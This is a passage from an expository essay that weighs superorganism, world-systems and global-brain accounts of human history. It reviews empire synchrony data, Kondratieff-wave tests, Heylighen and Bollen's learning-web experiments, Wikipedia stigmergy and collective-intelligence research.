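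This is good evidence that societies grew more complex in similar ways in different parts of the world, but it doesn't show that they were becoming organisms. A large population needs food, roads and officials whether or not natural selection acts on the society as a whole, and the nine characteristics do not measure whether societies reproduce. Peter Turchin argued in *Ultrasociety* that war, and especially new military technologies such as chariots and firearms, drove the growth of large societies. If he is right, the best-documented cause of larger societies is competition with rivals, which a world society would not have.

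In 2021, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood went further and argued that human inheritance is changing from mainly genetic to mainly cultural, and that societies are becoming the new individuals. They reasoned that culture adapts faster than genes and that much useful culture belongs to groups more than to individuals, so culture increasingly solves problems that genetic evolution would otherwise have had to solve. Eyeglasses, for instance, reduce the disadvantage of poor eyesight, but making them takes many specialists.

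The part about inheritance is plausible, but the part about individuals faces the problem that societies seldom have offspring. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) argues that natural selection builds complex adaptations in things that reproduce. Societies mostly grow or survive, and growth alone has much less power to build adaptations. The biologist Daniel McShea, whose reasoning Nejad Kourki follows, compares such growth to a clump of aspen spreading over a hillside. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, adds that forager bands changed members too often to be clear units, while whole language groups were too loosely organised to act as one.

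Dinah Davison and Richard Michod try to avoid this objection by treating a set of cultural traditions, such as the tools and techniques for hunting large animals, as the unit that evolves. Nejad Kourki replies that such traditions are more like an animal's traits than like an animal. He accepts that human history may contain major transitions in a broader sense, as long as nobody assumes that societies have become individuals like bees' nests or bodies.

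*Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) examines size, specialisation and whether the parts can survive alone. It identifies six steps, from the first farming settlements to cities, city-states, kingdoms and empires, and then, more tentatively, to a single global network. Size and specialisation have clearly increased, but no society has a separate class of people who do all the reproducing. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023) finds other similarities with multicellular organisms, including communication and mutual dependence for survival. Humans do have these features, but so do the parties to any long-lasting trade.

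Waring and Wood's later work makes the global claim harder to defend. In a paper with Szathmáry, they proposed that competition between cultural groups drove human domination of the biosphere, a proposal described in *Evolution and sustainability*, a survey of research on humanity's effects on the planet. They also concluded that humanity is not divided into groups in a way that would let worldwide rules for protecting the environment evolve by the same process, and that established patterns of competition between groups would work against such rules. This is the one-Earth objection again, although Waring and Wood think that a human transition is under way.

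### People and AI as one unit

Rainey thinks it is practically impossible for humans to go through a transition like that of bees. It would require groups that reproduce as wholes, and individuals would have strong reasons to break away from them. He thinks a more likely route is a partnership between different kinds of things, like the merger of simple cells that produced complex ones. The partners need not be related, but they must pass their association on to the next generation.

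In Rainey's scenario, a law requires everybody to carry an AI device that learns from its owner. Parents copy the contents of their devices to new ones for their children, who would then inherit both genes and software. If some combinations of the two led to more surviving children, natural selection would act on the combination, and people might eventually become unable to live without their devices. Rainey warns that governments or religious groups could use such a system to control behaviour.

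The logic is sound, but today's AI systems do not spread in this way. Companies supply the same model to millions of unrelated people and replace it within months or years, so parents and children do not share a distinctive system that lasts for generations. Any selection would also be slow, because a human generation is about 25 to 30 years. Rainey's scenario would produce billions of separate person-device pairs, which could compete with one another as people do now. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a pair that evolved as a unit would need further organisation to think as one.

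### What would count against the claim

The strict claim, that humanity is becoming an individual in the biological sense, already fails an important test, because people still reproduce independently and the world as a whole does not reproduce. A looser claim, which evidence could also count against, is only that people are becoming so dependent on one another, and so good at restraining free riders, that the world increasingly acts as a unit.

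One test of whether countries are forming a global society, as cells formed animals, is whether they can still survive separately. Most cells of an animal soon die outside the body, whereas countries that lose much of their trade generally become poorer but survive. World trade rose quickly as a share of output before 2008 but has not risen much since. If that share fell for several decades while countries kept prospering, they would not be developing the growing dependence on one another that such a transition requires. A short fall would prove little, since empires have broken up many times without ending the long-term growth of societies.

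Carmel predicts that a society's regulation of its members should rise as a transition proceeds and fall only suddenly, after a collapse. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow give evidence against a simple version of this prediction, describing early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine that were large and complex without the same degree of control from above. More recent history is mixed. As many European states grew more complex, they ended serfdom and compulsory religion but expanded taxation, schooling and official records. Testing the prediction properly would require an agreed measure of control.

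The claim could be tested at the world level by looking at agreements that are burdensome to keep and easy to cheat on. If it is right, more of these agreements should acquire effective penalties, as the Montreal Protocol did, and countries should accept those penalties even without a common enemy. Several more decades in which powerful countries leave such agreements without consequences would be strong evidence against the claim.

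## World-systems: history as the growth of one connected society

World-systems theorists also think that societies have grown more dependent on one another, but they do not claim that societies are turning into an organism. They expect many ties between societies to be exploitative, so they don't have to explain how people overcame free riding on a world scale. But they must decide which societies belong to one system, and show that the system changes in ways that a historian of single countries would miss.

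### Wallerstein's world-economy

In *The Rise and Future Demise of the World Capitalist System* (1974), the American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein defined a world-system as a unit with a single division of labour and several cultures. He called it a world-empire if one government ruled all of it, as in Rome, and a world-economy otherwise. Wallerstein argued that the modern world-economy took shape in Europe in the sixteenth century and lasted because no state managed to conquer the rest.

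He divided it into three zones. Core countries, such as the Dutch Republic, had skilled, well-paid work and strong states. Peripheral countries, such as Poland, used serfs, slaves or very poor workers to produce grain or raw materials for export. The semi-periphery, which included much of southern Europe, traded on poor terms with the core and on good terms with the periphery.

Surplus moves towards the core through ordinary trade. Suppose a bolt of Dutch cloth and a sack of Polish grain each take ten days of work, but a day's pay is four times higher in the Dutch Republic. If prices follow wages, one bolt costs four sacks, so the Poles give forty days of work for ten. Wallerstein thought wages largely reflected power, and *Sociocultural Systems* describes him as regarding markets within and between countries as heavily distorted by it. Someone who thinks wages reflect productivity will see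 no exploitation in this exchange.

*World System Theory, a review* explains how he thought the system grows. Firms compete until they produce more than people can afford to buy. In the slump that follows, workers fight for and win a larger share of income, which they spend, so demand recovers. Labour now costs more, so firms in the core restore their profits by bringing in new regions where people work for very little.

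By about 1900 capitalism had hardly any new regions left to expand into. In later books Wallerstein argued that cheap labour was running out as villagers moved to cities, that taxes were rising as voters asked for schools, health care and pensions, and that firms could no longer use up resources and dump waste for free. He concluded that profits would eventually be too small to keep capitalism going, and that its final crisis had already begun and would last until roughly the middle of this century. He argued that even large revolts change little while a system is stable, but that small actions near its end can decide what replaces it. He thought capitalism's successor could be more equal or more oppressive, and that nobody could know which in advance. Profits have not yet fallen as he expected; American companies' profits have taken a larger share of national income since 2010 than in the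 1980s.

### One system or many

Andre Gunder Frank, an economist, and Barry Gills, a political scientist, denied that the system began in the sixteenth century. *A Structural Theory of the Five Thousand Year World System* traced features that Wallerstein considered modern back to the first states of Mesopotamia. These included the accumulation of capital, a centre that exploits a periphery, rivalry for leadership and long economic cycles. *The Five Thousand Year World System in Theory and Praxis* presented this continuity as a correction to history centred on Europe. Frank and Gills argued that the rise of the West moved the centre of an old system rather than creating a new one.

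Much of the dispute is about which trade counts. Wallerstein counted bulk goods such as grain and timber but left out luxuries, because he thought most people's lives would go on unchanged without them. The anthropologist Jane Schneider criticised this emphasis in 1977, arguing that rulers used luxuries to reward their followers, so a ruler who lost his supply of silk or gold could lose his power (Hall and Chase-Dunn 1993).

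The American sociologists Christopher Chase-Dunn and Thomas Hall mapped four networks instead of choosing one kind of connection to define a world-system. Bulk goods move within the smallest network, because they cost too much to carry far. States that fight or ally with one another form a larger political-military network. Both lie inside wider networks that carry prestige goods (luxuries) and information. Rome and Han China were in the same prestige-goods network, since Romans bought Chinese silk, but in separate political-military networks, since their armies never fought each other.

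By this method, many small systems merged into larger ones, and a nearly global political-military network appeared only in recent centuries. *Uneven Political Development*, from Chase-Dunn's research group, calls the idea of an eternal global system "profoundly misleading". Frank and Gills claim less than that, since their 5,000-year system covers only Africa, Europe and Asia.

### Leading powers, long waves and growing connection

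The political scientist George Modelski described world politics since about 1500 as a series of cycles, each lasting about a century. A global war leaves one state in the lead, usually because it has the strongest navy. The leader keeps order and protects trade, but this is expensive and other countries catch up, until rivals fight another global war. Modelski counted five cycles, led by Portugal, the Dutch Republic, Britain (twice) and the United States. Wallerstein counted only three leaders and left out Portugal, so the theory rests on three to five cases.

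In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff reported shorter waves of about 50 years in prices, interest rates, trade and production. The most popular explanation comes from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that innovations come in clusters. Growth speeds up as firms adopt a set of new techniques on a large scale, then slows as the opportunities run out. Writers in this tradition associate one wave with steel and electricity, the next with oil and cars, and the latest with computers. Modelski and the political scientist William Thompson fitted two Kondratieff waves into each cycle of leadership.

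The networks have also grown since the days when people carried goods on their backs or in small boats. *The Development of World-Systems* describes this growth as uneven and wave-like. Korotayev's population equations depend on it, since they assume that inventions spread through one World System.

Modelski, Thompson and the long-wave researcher Tessaleno Devezas combined these ideas in *Globalization as Evolutionary Process* (2008), which they edited. Denemark (2011), in *A Review of Globalization as Evolutionary Process*, called it an impressive attempt and praised its clear definition of globalization as the emergence of worldwide institutions. Modelski regarded each cycle as a round of learning in which people propose answers to a global problem and form coalitions around them. One coalition wins, in the past through a global war, and then spreads its answer. Longer rounds follow the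 same steps. His *Long-Term Trends in World Politics* dates an information revolution from 1850, a democratic transition from 1975 and a period of global political organisation from 2080.

The main weakness is that globalization has happened only once. Modelski and Devezas admitted this in a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Political Globalization is Global Political Evolution*, and added that globalization might not reach its final form for another thousand years. They tried to get around the problem by dividing globalization into smaller processes. Even so, a timetable that runs past 2080 extrapolates from a pattern that has repeated very few times.

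Korotayev and the Russian scholar Leonid Grinin also base forecasts on cycles. Their *Kondratieff Waves in the Global Studies Perspective* (2014) treats Kondratieff waves as a feature of the World System's industrial period. In other work they expect a sixth wave built around medical technology, with its main breakthroughs in the 2030s and 2040s. *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* forecasts that growth will slow in developing countries too from the sixth wave on.

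### Did empires rise and fall together?

If distant regions belonged to one system, their fortunes should have been connected. Chase-Dunn accidentally found evidence of this while studying cities. *When north-south relations were east-west* reports that the largest cities in East Asia and in the region from Western Asia to the Mediterranean seemed to grow and shrink together between 500 BC and AD 1500.

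Chase-Dunn, Hall and Manning (1998), in *Rise and Fall*, tested whether empires did the same. They used Rein Taagepera's estimates of territory, taken from historical atlases, and recorded the size of the largest empire in each region every ten years from 1500 BC to AD 1800. They then calculated correlations, where 1 means two series move in perfect step and 0 means no relation. In the table, "West" is Western Asia and the Mediterranean.

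| Comparison of largest empires | West and East Asia | West and India | East Asia and India |
|---|---|---|---|
| All empires | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Without empires that spanned two regions | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| The same, with the long-term upward trend removed | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Changes from decade to decade, without shared empires | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The Mongol empire, which briefly joined the two ends of Asia, appears in both series and accounts for part of the highest figure. The strictest test still gives a correlation of 0.41, so changes in one region account for about 17% of the variation in the other. The sizes of the second-largest empires did not move together, and neither did the gap in size between the largest and second-largest.

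The 331 decades of data also provide less evidence than they seem to, because Taagepera had estimates for only some years and the researchers filled in the rest along straight lines. In their sample of the data, Egypt grows by a constant amount in each of the five decades after 1500 BC and shrinks by a constant amount in each of the next nine, so these fourteen changes contain only two pieces of information. The synchrony is usually dated from about 140 BC to 1800, as in *Middlemen and Marcher States*. If Frank was right that a cycle of growth and decline takes about 400 years, that period contains only about five cycles, though Chase-Dunn and colleagues found little support for his dates.

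Even a real correlation may not come from contact, since a drought could weaken Rome and China at the same time even if neither had heard of the other. Chase-Dunn and colleagues also considered epidemics that spread along trade routes, and nomads from the Central Asian steppe who attacked or traded with empires at both ends. The timing favours explanations that involve contact. Between 1500 and 250 BC the correlation between West and East was −0.20, and it became positive only with the rise of Rome and the Han dynasty, when the silk trade was growing. If a shared climate were the cause, some synchrony should have appeared earlier, although the early data are poor.

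The results count against Frank and Gills's claim of a single ancient system. Egypt and Mesopotamia traded luxuries from early on, yet between 3000 and 1500 BC their cities and empires did not rise and fall together. India traded with both ends of Asia, but the rise and fall of its cities and empires matched theirs only loosely. Chase-Dunn and colleagues suggest that Indian traders could switch between mountain passes, sea lanes and Southeast Asian ports when one route closed.

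### Too few waves

Kondratieff fitted a trend to each series, subtracted it and took a nine-year moving average of what was left. His trends were often cubic curves, and a cubic fitted by least squares must cross the data at least four times. This divides the data into at least five stretches, alternately above and below the trend. In a 125-year series, that makes at least two and a half waves, averaging 50 years or less, even if the economy has no cycle. Eugen Slutsky, who worked under Kondratieff in Moscow, showed that averaging random numbers also produces smooth waves, because neighbouring averages share most of their numbers.

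This is hard to settle because the records are short. *A Wavelet Investigation of Periodic Long Swings in the Economy* gives the lengths of twelve of Kondratieff's series, and *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010) reviews later tests before presenting its own.

| Who looked for waves | Data | Years | Waves of 50 years that would fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
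| Nikolai Kondratieff | Twelve series for England, France and the United States | 63 to 143 | 1.3 to 2.9 | Waves after smoothing |
| Thomas Kuczynski | World production, exports and inventions, 1850–1976 | 127 | 2.5 | A 60-year cycle that could be random |
| Rainer Metz, in 1992 | Output of eight European countries, 1850–1979 | 130 | 2.6 | Waves, a finding he later withdrew |
| Korotayev and Tsirel | Growth of world output, 1871–2007 | 137 | 2.7 | Significant only with 1914–1946 replaced |

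Korotayev and Tsirel used spectral analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each explains. In the original data, the 52-year cycle explained about 5% of the variation and was not statistically significant. They then replaced growth in every year from 1914 to 1946 with a constant, arguing that wars and the Depression had obscured the pattern. The 52-year cycle still just missed the usual 5% significance threshold, and it passed only when they counted a 17-year cycle as part of the same wave.

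This result is weak because the replacement removes almost a quarter of the data, and because anyone who thinks, as Modelski did, that global wars are part of the world's cycles can't treat them as outside disturbances. The 17-year cycle is also doubtful. Vadim Kufenko tested several cycle lengths at once in other data and judged cycles of about that length likely to be spurious.

Korotayev and Tsirel also compared average growth in seven successive phases and found that it alternated between faster and slower. For example, growth averaged 2.6% a year in 1895–1913, 1.5% in 1914–1946 and 4.8% in 1947–1973. Seven random numbers would alternate in the same order about 5% of the time. But researchers had dated the phases partly by when growth changed, so a coincidence is more likely than that.

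Other researchers disagree about whether the waves exist. Diebolt, in *Cliometrics of Economic Cycles in France*, found no dominant cycle, short or long, in French data from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Metz (2011), in *Do Kondratieff waves exist?*, used British output per person to show how much the answer depends on unusual years and breaks in the trend. Hecht (2023), in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, used Kondratieff's data and longer records from the Bank of England. He estimated trend and cycles together, which avoids having to choose a trend first, and again found a cycle of about fifty years. Longer records are the best reply to the complaint that there are too few cycles. But cycles from before industrialisation would be hard to reconcile with the view of Korotayev and Grinin, who date the waves from the industrial period.

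The forecasts have not settled the matter either. After the 2008 crisis, Korotayev and Tsirel could not decide whether a long downswing had just begun or a new upswing would peak in 2018–2020. *The Recent Global Crisis under the Light of the Long Wave Theory* predicted a decade of worldwide expansion. Later lists of the waves, including the one in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves*, start a downswing in 2007–2008. The theory fits both a boom and a slump after the same crisis, so it is of little use for forecasting.

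### Trade, class and the choice of boundaries

The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1977 that trade could not have caused capitalism. Western demand for grain affected English and Polish landlords alike, but English landlords rented their land to farmers who competed by improving it, while Polish lords forced more work out of serfs. Brenner concluded that the outcome depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants. Wallerstein replied that both arrangements were parts of one economy, in which Dutch towns could specialise because Polish serfs grew their grain. That may explain why both arrangements lasted, but not why serfdom tightened in Poland and disappeared in England.

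In 1977 the sociologist Theda Skocpol criticized Wallerstein's claim that core countries had strong states. The Dutch Republic and England had small bureaucracies compared with the absolute monarchies, yet they did better in the world economy than Spain. Wallerstein later judged a state's strength largely by how well it served its own merchants and producers. The Dutch state was strong by that measure, but the measure comes close to defining strong states as the ones that succeed.

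Boundaries raise a similar problem. With four networks to choose from, a researcher can pick the one that makes two regions look connected, or unconnected. Denemark and Hall, in *Bounding Human Interaction Networks*, accept that claims about long-run globalization mean little without a method for mapping where systems end. Chase-Dunn and Hall also ask at each level whether exploitation exists, whereas Wallerstein built it into his definition of the zones. The tests on empires show why a method for setting boundaries matters. Luxury trade linked Rome with China, both with India, and Egypt with Mesopotamia. Rome and China rose and fell in strong synchrony, their synchrony with India was weak, and Egypt and Mesopotamia showed none. Luxury trade alone therefore does not predict whether regions will rise and fall together.

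### Integration, collapse or a change of system

World-systems theorists offer several possible futures, none of which depends on a single date. Chase-Dunn et al. describe how, over 12,000 years, many small bands, tribes and chiefdoms gave way to far fewer large states and empires, and they include a world state as a possible next step. The Seshat data on past societies show a similar growth in scale, but growth was not steady everywhere. India's Mauryan empire of the fourth century BC was nearly as large as the Mughal empire some two thousand years later.

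All the large empires of the past eventually declined, and a modern decline could spread further because trade and finance now reach nearly every country. Wallerstein's structural crisis is different because trade and cities could survive it while economic rules changed, for example if states or cooperatives replaced the private investors who now decide what people produce.

If Chase-Dunn and colleagues are right about India, the damage from a breakdown would depend largely on how many alternative routes and suppliers remained. Ships that cannot use the Suez Canal can sail around southern Africa, which adds a week or two to the trip. Buyers of the most advanced computer chips have much less choice, because factories in Taiwan make most of them.

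## How a world network could learn, and how well it does

According to the global-brain hypothesis, the connections between societies get better at solving problems. World-systems theory explains how societies came to depend on one another but doesn't include this claim. In the mid-1990s Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen worked out how the World Wide Web could learn from its readers, and they tested the idea on a small network of words. Researchers have since measured how well groups and large networks think together, with mixed results. Many people now ask language models their questions instead of asking one another.

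### Three rules for a learning web

Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, compared the Web to a memory, because links connect related pages much as associations connect ideas. But the Web of the time learned nothing by itself. People who wrote pages added the links, and each knew only a tiny part of the Web, so many related pages were not linked.

The remedy came from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that the connection between two nerve cells strengthens when both are active at nearly the same time. On the Web, the connection between two pages would likewise strengthen when a reader opened one after the other.

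Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, gave every link a weight and listed the links on each page from strongest to weakest. Whenever a reader follows a link, the "frequency" rule adds 1 to its weight, and the "symmetry" rule adds 0.3 to the link in the opposite direction. The "transitivity" rule adds 0.5 to the link from a page to the one the reader reaches two steps later. The table follows one reader from page A to page B and then to page C.

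| Reader's move | A→B | B→A | B→C | C→B | A→C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | +1 | +0.3 | – | – | – |
| From B to C | – | – | +1 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

The reader never clicked a link from A to C, and may not have seen one, because each page shows only its ten strongest links. Suppose the tenth link on page A has a weight of 3.2. After seven readers have gone from A through B to C, the hidden link has a weight of 3.5, enough to appear on the page. Each reader who then goes straight to C adds 1 to the direct link and nothing to the link from A to B. The direct link therefore grows faster than the link to B once more than a third of the readers travelling from A to C use it. If they continue from C to D, a link from A to D starts to form, so a long path can eventually shrink to one step.

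The rules can also connect pages that share a neighbour. If many readers go from "dog" to "pet", the symmetry rule builds up a link from "pet" to "dog". A reader who then goes from "cat" to "pet" to "dog" strengthens a link from "cat" to "dog".

Some suggestions will be bad. For example, a reader who goes from "cat" to "milk" and then to "cheese" strengthens a link from "cat" to "cheese". Bollen and Heylighen expected readers to ignore such links, so they would stay weak while useful ones grew stronger. They chose the size of the bonuses by judgement and thought the exact values were unimportant.

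No rule lowers a weight, though, so new links take longer to appear as the weights grow. If the tenth link on page A had a weight of 100, the link to C would appear only after more than 200 journeys through B. Such a web learns fast at first and then hardly changes. Ants avoid this problem because the scent on their trails evaporates. *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (Heylighen, 2002) includes the weakening of rarely used links in its description of learning, but the experiments had no such rule.

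### The experiments with 150 words

To test the rules, Bollen and Heylighen built a web of the 150 most common English nouns, one per page, with tiny random weights on all the links. Each visitor started at a random word, saw the ten words with the strongest links to it, and clicked the one that seemed most closely related. This opened that word's page, with ten more choices. They ran the experiment twice, three months apart, with new visitors and new random weights, and used the symmetry rule only in the second run.

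In *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, Bollen and Heylighen estimate that about 600 people took part in each run, based on the number of page requests and about ten requests per visit. The earlier run received 4,600 requests, so 460 people may be closer for that one.

The table shows how the links from the word "mind" changed. The number of selections covers the whole web.

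| Selections | Ten strongest links from "mind" |
|---|---|
| 0 | table, order, figure, party, question, school, act, history, fact, wife |
| 600 | thought, idea, research, problem, need, light, development, change, view, law |
| 4,200 | thought, idea, knowledge, view, education, theory, development, research, change, problem |

After 600 selections, an average of only four per word, most of the list already made sense. Words also formed groups that nobody had defined in advance, such as "age", "century", "day" and "week". The symmetry or transitivity rule suggested at least six of the twenty strongest links in the later run before visitors had clicked them.

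The network learned poorly for less popular words. Many paths led to a cluster of words about knowledge and thinking, and visitors who arrived there tended to stay, so words outside it got few clicks. The symmetry rule reduced this effect by creating links that led back out.

The final weights in the two webs had a correlation of 0.58, so the weights in one web accounted for about a third of the variation in the other. The runs used different rules, so some difference was likely, but chance may also have mattered. Visitors mostly clicked words near the top of the list, which kept those words there.

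Bollen and Heylighen then wrote a program that browsed like a person with a known set of associations, and let it train twenty new webs with 3,000 selections each. The webs had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another and 0.82 with the program's associations. Those associations came from the webs that people had trained. Bollen and Heylighen admitted that this looked circular, but argued that any structured set would have worked. The result shows that the rules can recover a set of associations from the clicks of a reader who follows it. Bollen and Heylighen did not test whether people find information faster on such a web.

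Visitors were also told to choose related words, whereas people on the real Web click for many other reasons. Bollen and Heylighen's *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web* listed other limits, including that a real page's title may describe its text and pictures badly. To correct for this, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* proposed giving a link more weight the more interesting the reader found the pages at both ends.

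### What happened on the real Web

The Web as a whole never adopted the rules. A web server could find out which page a visitor had just left, but transitivity also requires the page before that, so Bollen and Heylighen asked for a change to the protocol that browsers and servers use. Since about 2020, the leading browsers have instead shared less by default, sending a new site only the address of the site a visitor came from, not the page.

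Companies did apply similar rules within their own sites. Online shops suggest products that other customers bought together, and video sites line up what other people watched next. These systems learn from use, but the companies keep the learned weights private, so a click on one site usually doesn't help the rest of the Web learn. The companies also adjust the systems to increase sales or viewing time.

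Heylighen and Bollen also wanted the Web to "think" through a method called spreading activation. A search gives each word in a question some activation, which then flows along links in proportion to their strength. In their example, a dog keeps licking a mirror and its owner wants to know why. Suppose "dog" starts with 1 unit and passes 0.6 to "animal", while "mirror" starts with 1 and passes 0.5 to "glass". If "animal" and "glass" each pass half of what they receive to an article about animals that touch glass, the article gets 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. It ranks above articles that receive activation along only one path, even though it contains neither "dog" nor "mirror".

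They expected such searches to answer practically any question whose answer was somewhere on the Web, even a vague one. Other engineers tried to reach this goal by sorting knowledge into formal categories that computers could read, but Heylighen reported in 2011 that this was much harder than they had expected, because people could not agree on the categories. Language models now answer vague questions well, though sometimes wrongly. They learned mainly from the text on the Web rather than from its links or from formal categories.

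### Stigmergy and Wikipedia

Visitors to the web of words never communicated with one another, but each made a small change to the weights, which influenced the next visitor. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term "stigmergy" in 1959 for this kind of coordination, through traces left in a shared medium. According to Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, Grassé wanted to understand how insects do tasks in the right order without a plan or direct contact. A termite drops its grain of soil where similar grains have already piled up, so the partly built nest guides further building.

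In *Stigmergy*, Heylighen uses Wikipedia as his main example of stigmergy among humans. A reader who notices a mistake in an article corrects it, and the new version prompts the next reader to make further changes. Nobody has to assign the work. He argues that this method copes with large numbers of people better than planning, which gets harder as more people take part.

Rezgui and Crowston, in *Stigmergic Coordination in Wikipedia*, examined how much editing happens this way. They searched the complete histories of two English Wikipedia articles for edits to a line that another edit had already changed. They counted a pair of edits as possible stigmergy if the later editor had never replied to the earlier one on the article's discussion page.

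| | "Abraham Lincoln" | "Business" |
|---|---|---|
| Edits without discussion | 16,065 | 5,209 |
| Share of all edits counted | 82% | 99% |
| Vandalism or its repair, as a share of edits without discussion | 35% | 68% |
| Substantial edits that followed substantial edits, as a share of edits without discussion | 29% | 13% |

Most editing in both articles took place without discussion, as Heylighen's account predicts, but much of this undiscussed editing consisted of people damaging the article and others repairing it. When the editors of "Abraham Lincoln" discussed their work, 60% of their edits were substantial changes that built on other substantial changes, twice the share for edits made without discussion. "Business", the weaker article, had almost no discussion.

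In a further sample of 61 Wikipedia articles, the better ones had more edits of every kind, and their editors cooperated more when they talked. Perhaps discussion improves articles, or perhaps popular subjects attract both discussion and good editors. The traces that editors leave in an article are enough for others to fix a spelling mistake or reverse vandalism, but agreeing on what an article about Lincoln should say seems to need conversation as well. Wikipedia also relies on written rules and on administrators who can block people.

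### Passing problems from one person to the next

In the 2010s, the Brussels research centre CLEA set up a Global Brain Institute to develop these ideas, with a large donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation. Its main model replaces web pages with "agents", which can be people or devices, and readers with "challenges". Heylighen's paper *Challenge Propagation* defines a challenge as something that prompts an agent to act, such as a problem or an opportunity.

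Suppose a farmer finds strange spots on her tomato leaves. She asks a neighbour, who rules out a lack of water and sends her photograph to a seed merchant. The merchant recognises a fungus and passes the question to a plant scientist, who suggests a treatment. Each person deals with part of the problem and passes on the rest. In PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain*, Heylighen describes a model in which a link gains weight whenever the recipient benefits from what arrives along it. The next question about leaves is then more likely to take the same route, and a shortcut from the farmer to the scientist could form.

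This improves on the 1996 rules, which rewarded every click, including clicks on useless pages. In the new model, spam wouldn't strengthen a link, because the recipient gains nothing from it. But people can enjoy and pass on a false rumour, and the links that carried it would get stronger. The model also counts only benefits to the recipient, not harm to others.

*The offer network protocol* (2016) applies the approach to exchange by proposing an online system that would match what people, machines and organisations offer with what others need. For example, a plumber wants Spanish lessons, a Spanish teacher needs a bicycle repaired, and a bicycle mechanic has a leaking pipe. No two of them can trade directly, but a program with all three offers and requests could arrange a three-way exchange. No system of this kind is in wide use, and money already makes such exchanges unnecessary in most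 cases.

### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

A network could be intelligent as a whole if it solved many kinds of problems better than its members' abilities would predict. Psychologists infer a general factor of intelligence in individuals because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation.

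Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained about 43% of the variation in their scores. The factor also predicted how well groups did on a more complex task that Woolley and colleagues had not used to calculate it. Its correlation with the average intelligence of a group's members was only 0.15. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if no one person did most of the talking.

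Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found almost the opposite in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no difference. That year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and judged the evidence for a general factor weak. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, replied in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), which pooled 22 studies of more than 5,000 people. They found the factor again, and how members worked together predicted it better than their skills did.

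The pooled data make it likely that some groups are better than others across different tasks, but how much of this comes from their members' ability is still in dispute. If Bates and Gupta are right, a global brain would get more intelligent mainly through cleverer members, whereas if Woolley is right, the way the network connects them matters more. Even then, the evidence comes from very small groups, and taking turns to speak has no clear equivalent among billions of people.

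### How influence can spoil a crowd's judgement

Large crowds can be very accurate when people judge separately, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people guess 60, 90, 110 and 150. Their guesses are off by 27.5 on average, but the average of the guesses, 102.5, is off by only 2.5. If they then hear the average and each moves halfway towards it, the average is still 102.5, but the guesses range only from 81 to 126, so the crowd looks surer without being more accurate. If everyone instead moves halfway towards the loudest person, who said 150, the average rises to 126.

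For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, questions such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar answers and grew more confident, but their average did not become reliably more accurate.

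Social influence can also make a crowd more accurate. Joshua Becker and colleagues (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, put 1,360 people into networks. When everyone had equal influence, the average guess improved, because people with worse guesses revised them more than people with better ones. When one person sat at the centre of the network, the crowd moved towards that person's guess, whether it was good or bad. Online networks, where a few accounts have millions of followers, look more like the centralised case.

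Lists sorted by popularity have a similar effect. In 2006, Matthew Salganik and colleagues published an experiment in which over 14,000 people could listen to and download 48 unknown songs. The researchers divided the visitors who could see download counts among eight "worlds", each with its own counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but other songs could be hits in one world and failures in another. Sorting the songs by downloads made success more unequal and harder to predict. Bollen and Heylighen's webs sorted their links in the same way, so some of the popular links in a large learning web would probably be popular by luck.

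### Why a large network need not regulate itself

In *Stewardship of global collective behavior*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2021) argued that there is no reason to expect a worldwide human network to keep its activity within safe limits, as a brain does. A school of fish turns together to avoid a predator because natural selection has shaped how fish respond to their neighbours. Online networks are a few decades old, and their designers mostly built them to hold attention.

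Bak-Coleman and colleagues described four changes from the conditions in which human social behaviour evolved. People now belong to networks of billions instead of small communities. Links between distant strangers let a rumour cross the world in a few steps. Messages can be copied perfectly, so they don't fade as they pass from person to person. Algorithms choose what people see next. The paper compared the study of these networks to conservation biology, where scientists have to give advice before they fully understand the system.

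This argument shows that self-regulation isn't automatic, but doesn't rule it out. Wikipedia repairs vandalism quickly because its members built the tools and rules to do it. Twitter had weaker safeguards. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi et al., 2018) traced about 126,000 stories there and found that the most widely shared 1% of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. People, rather than automated accounts, were mainly responsible for the difference. Spreading activation works only if activation goes to what is relevant, and on Twitter it seems to have gone to what was new instead.

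### Language models and the shared store of knowledge

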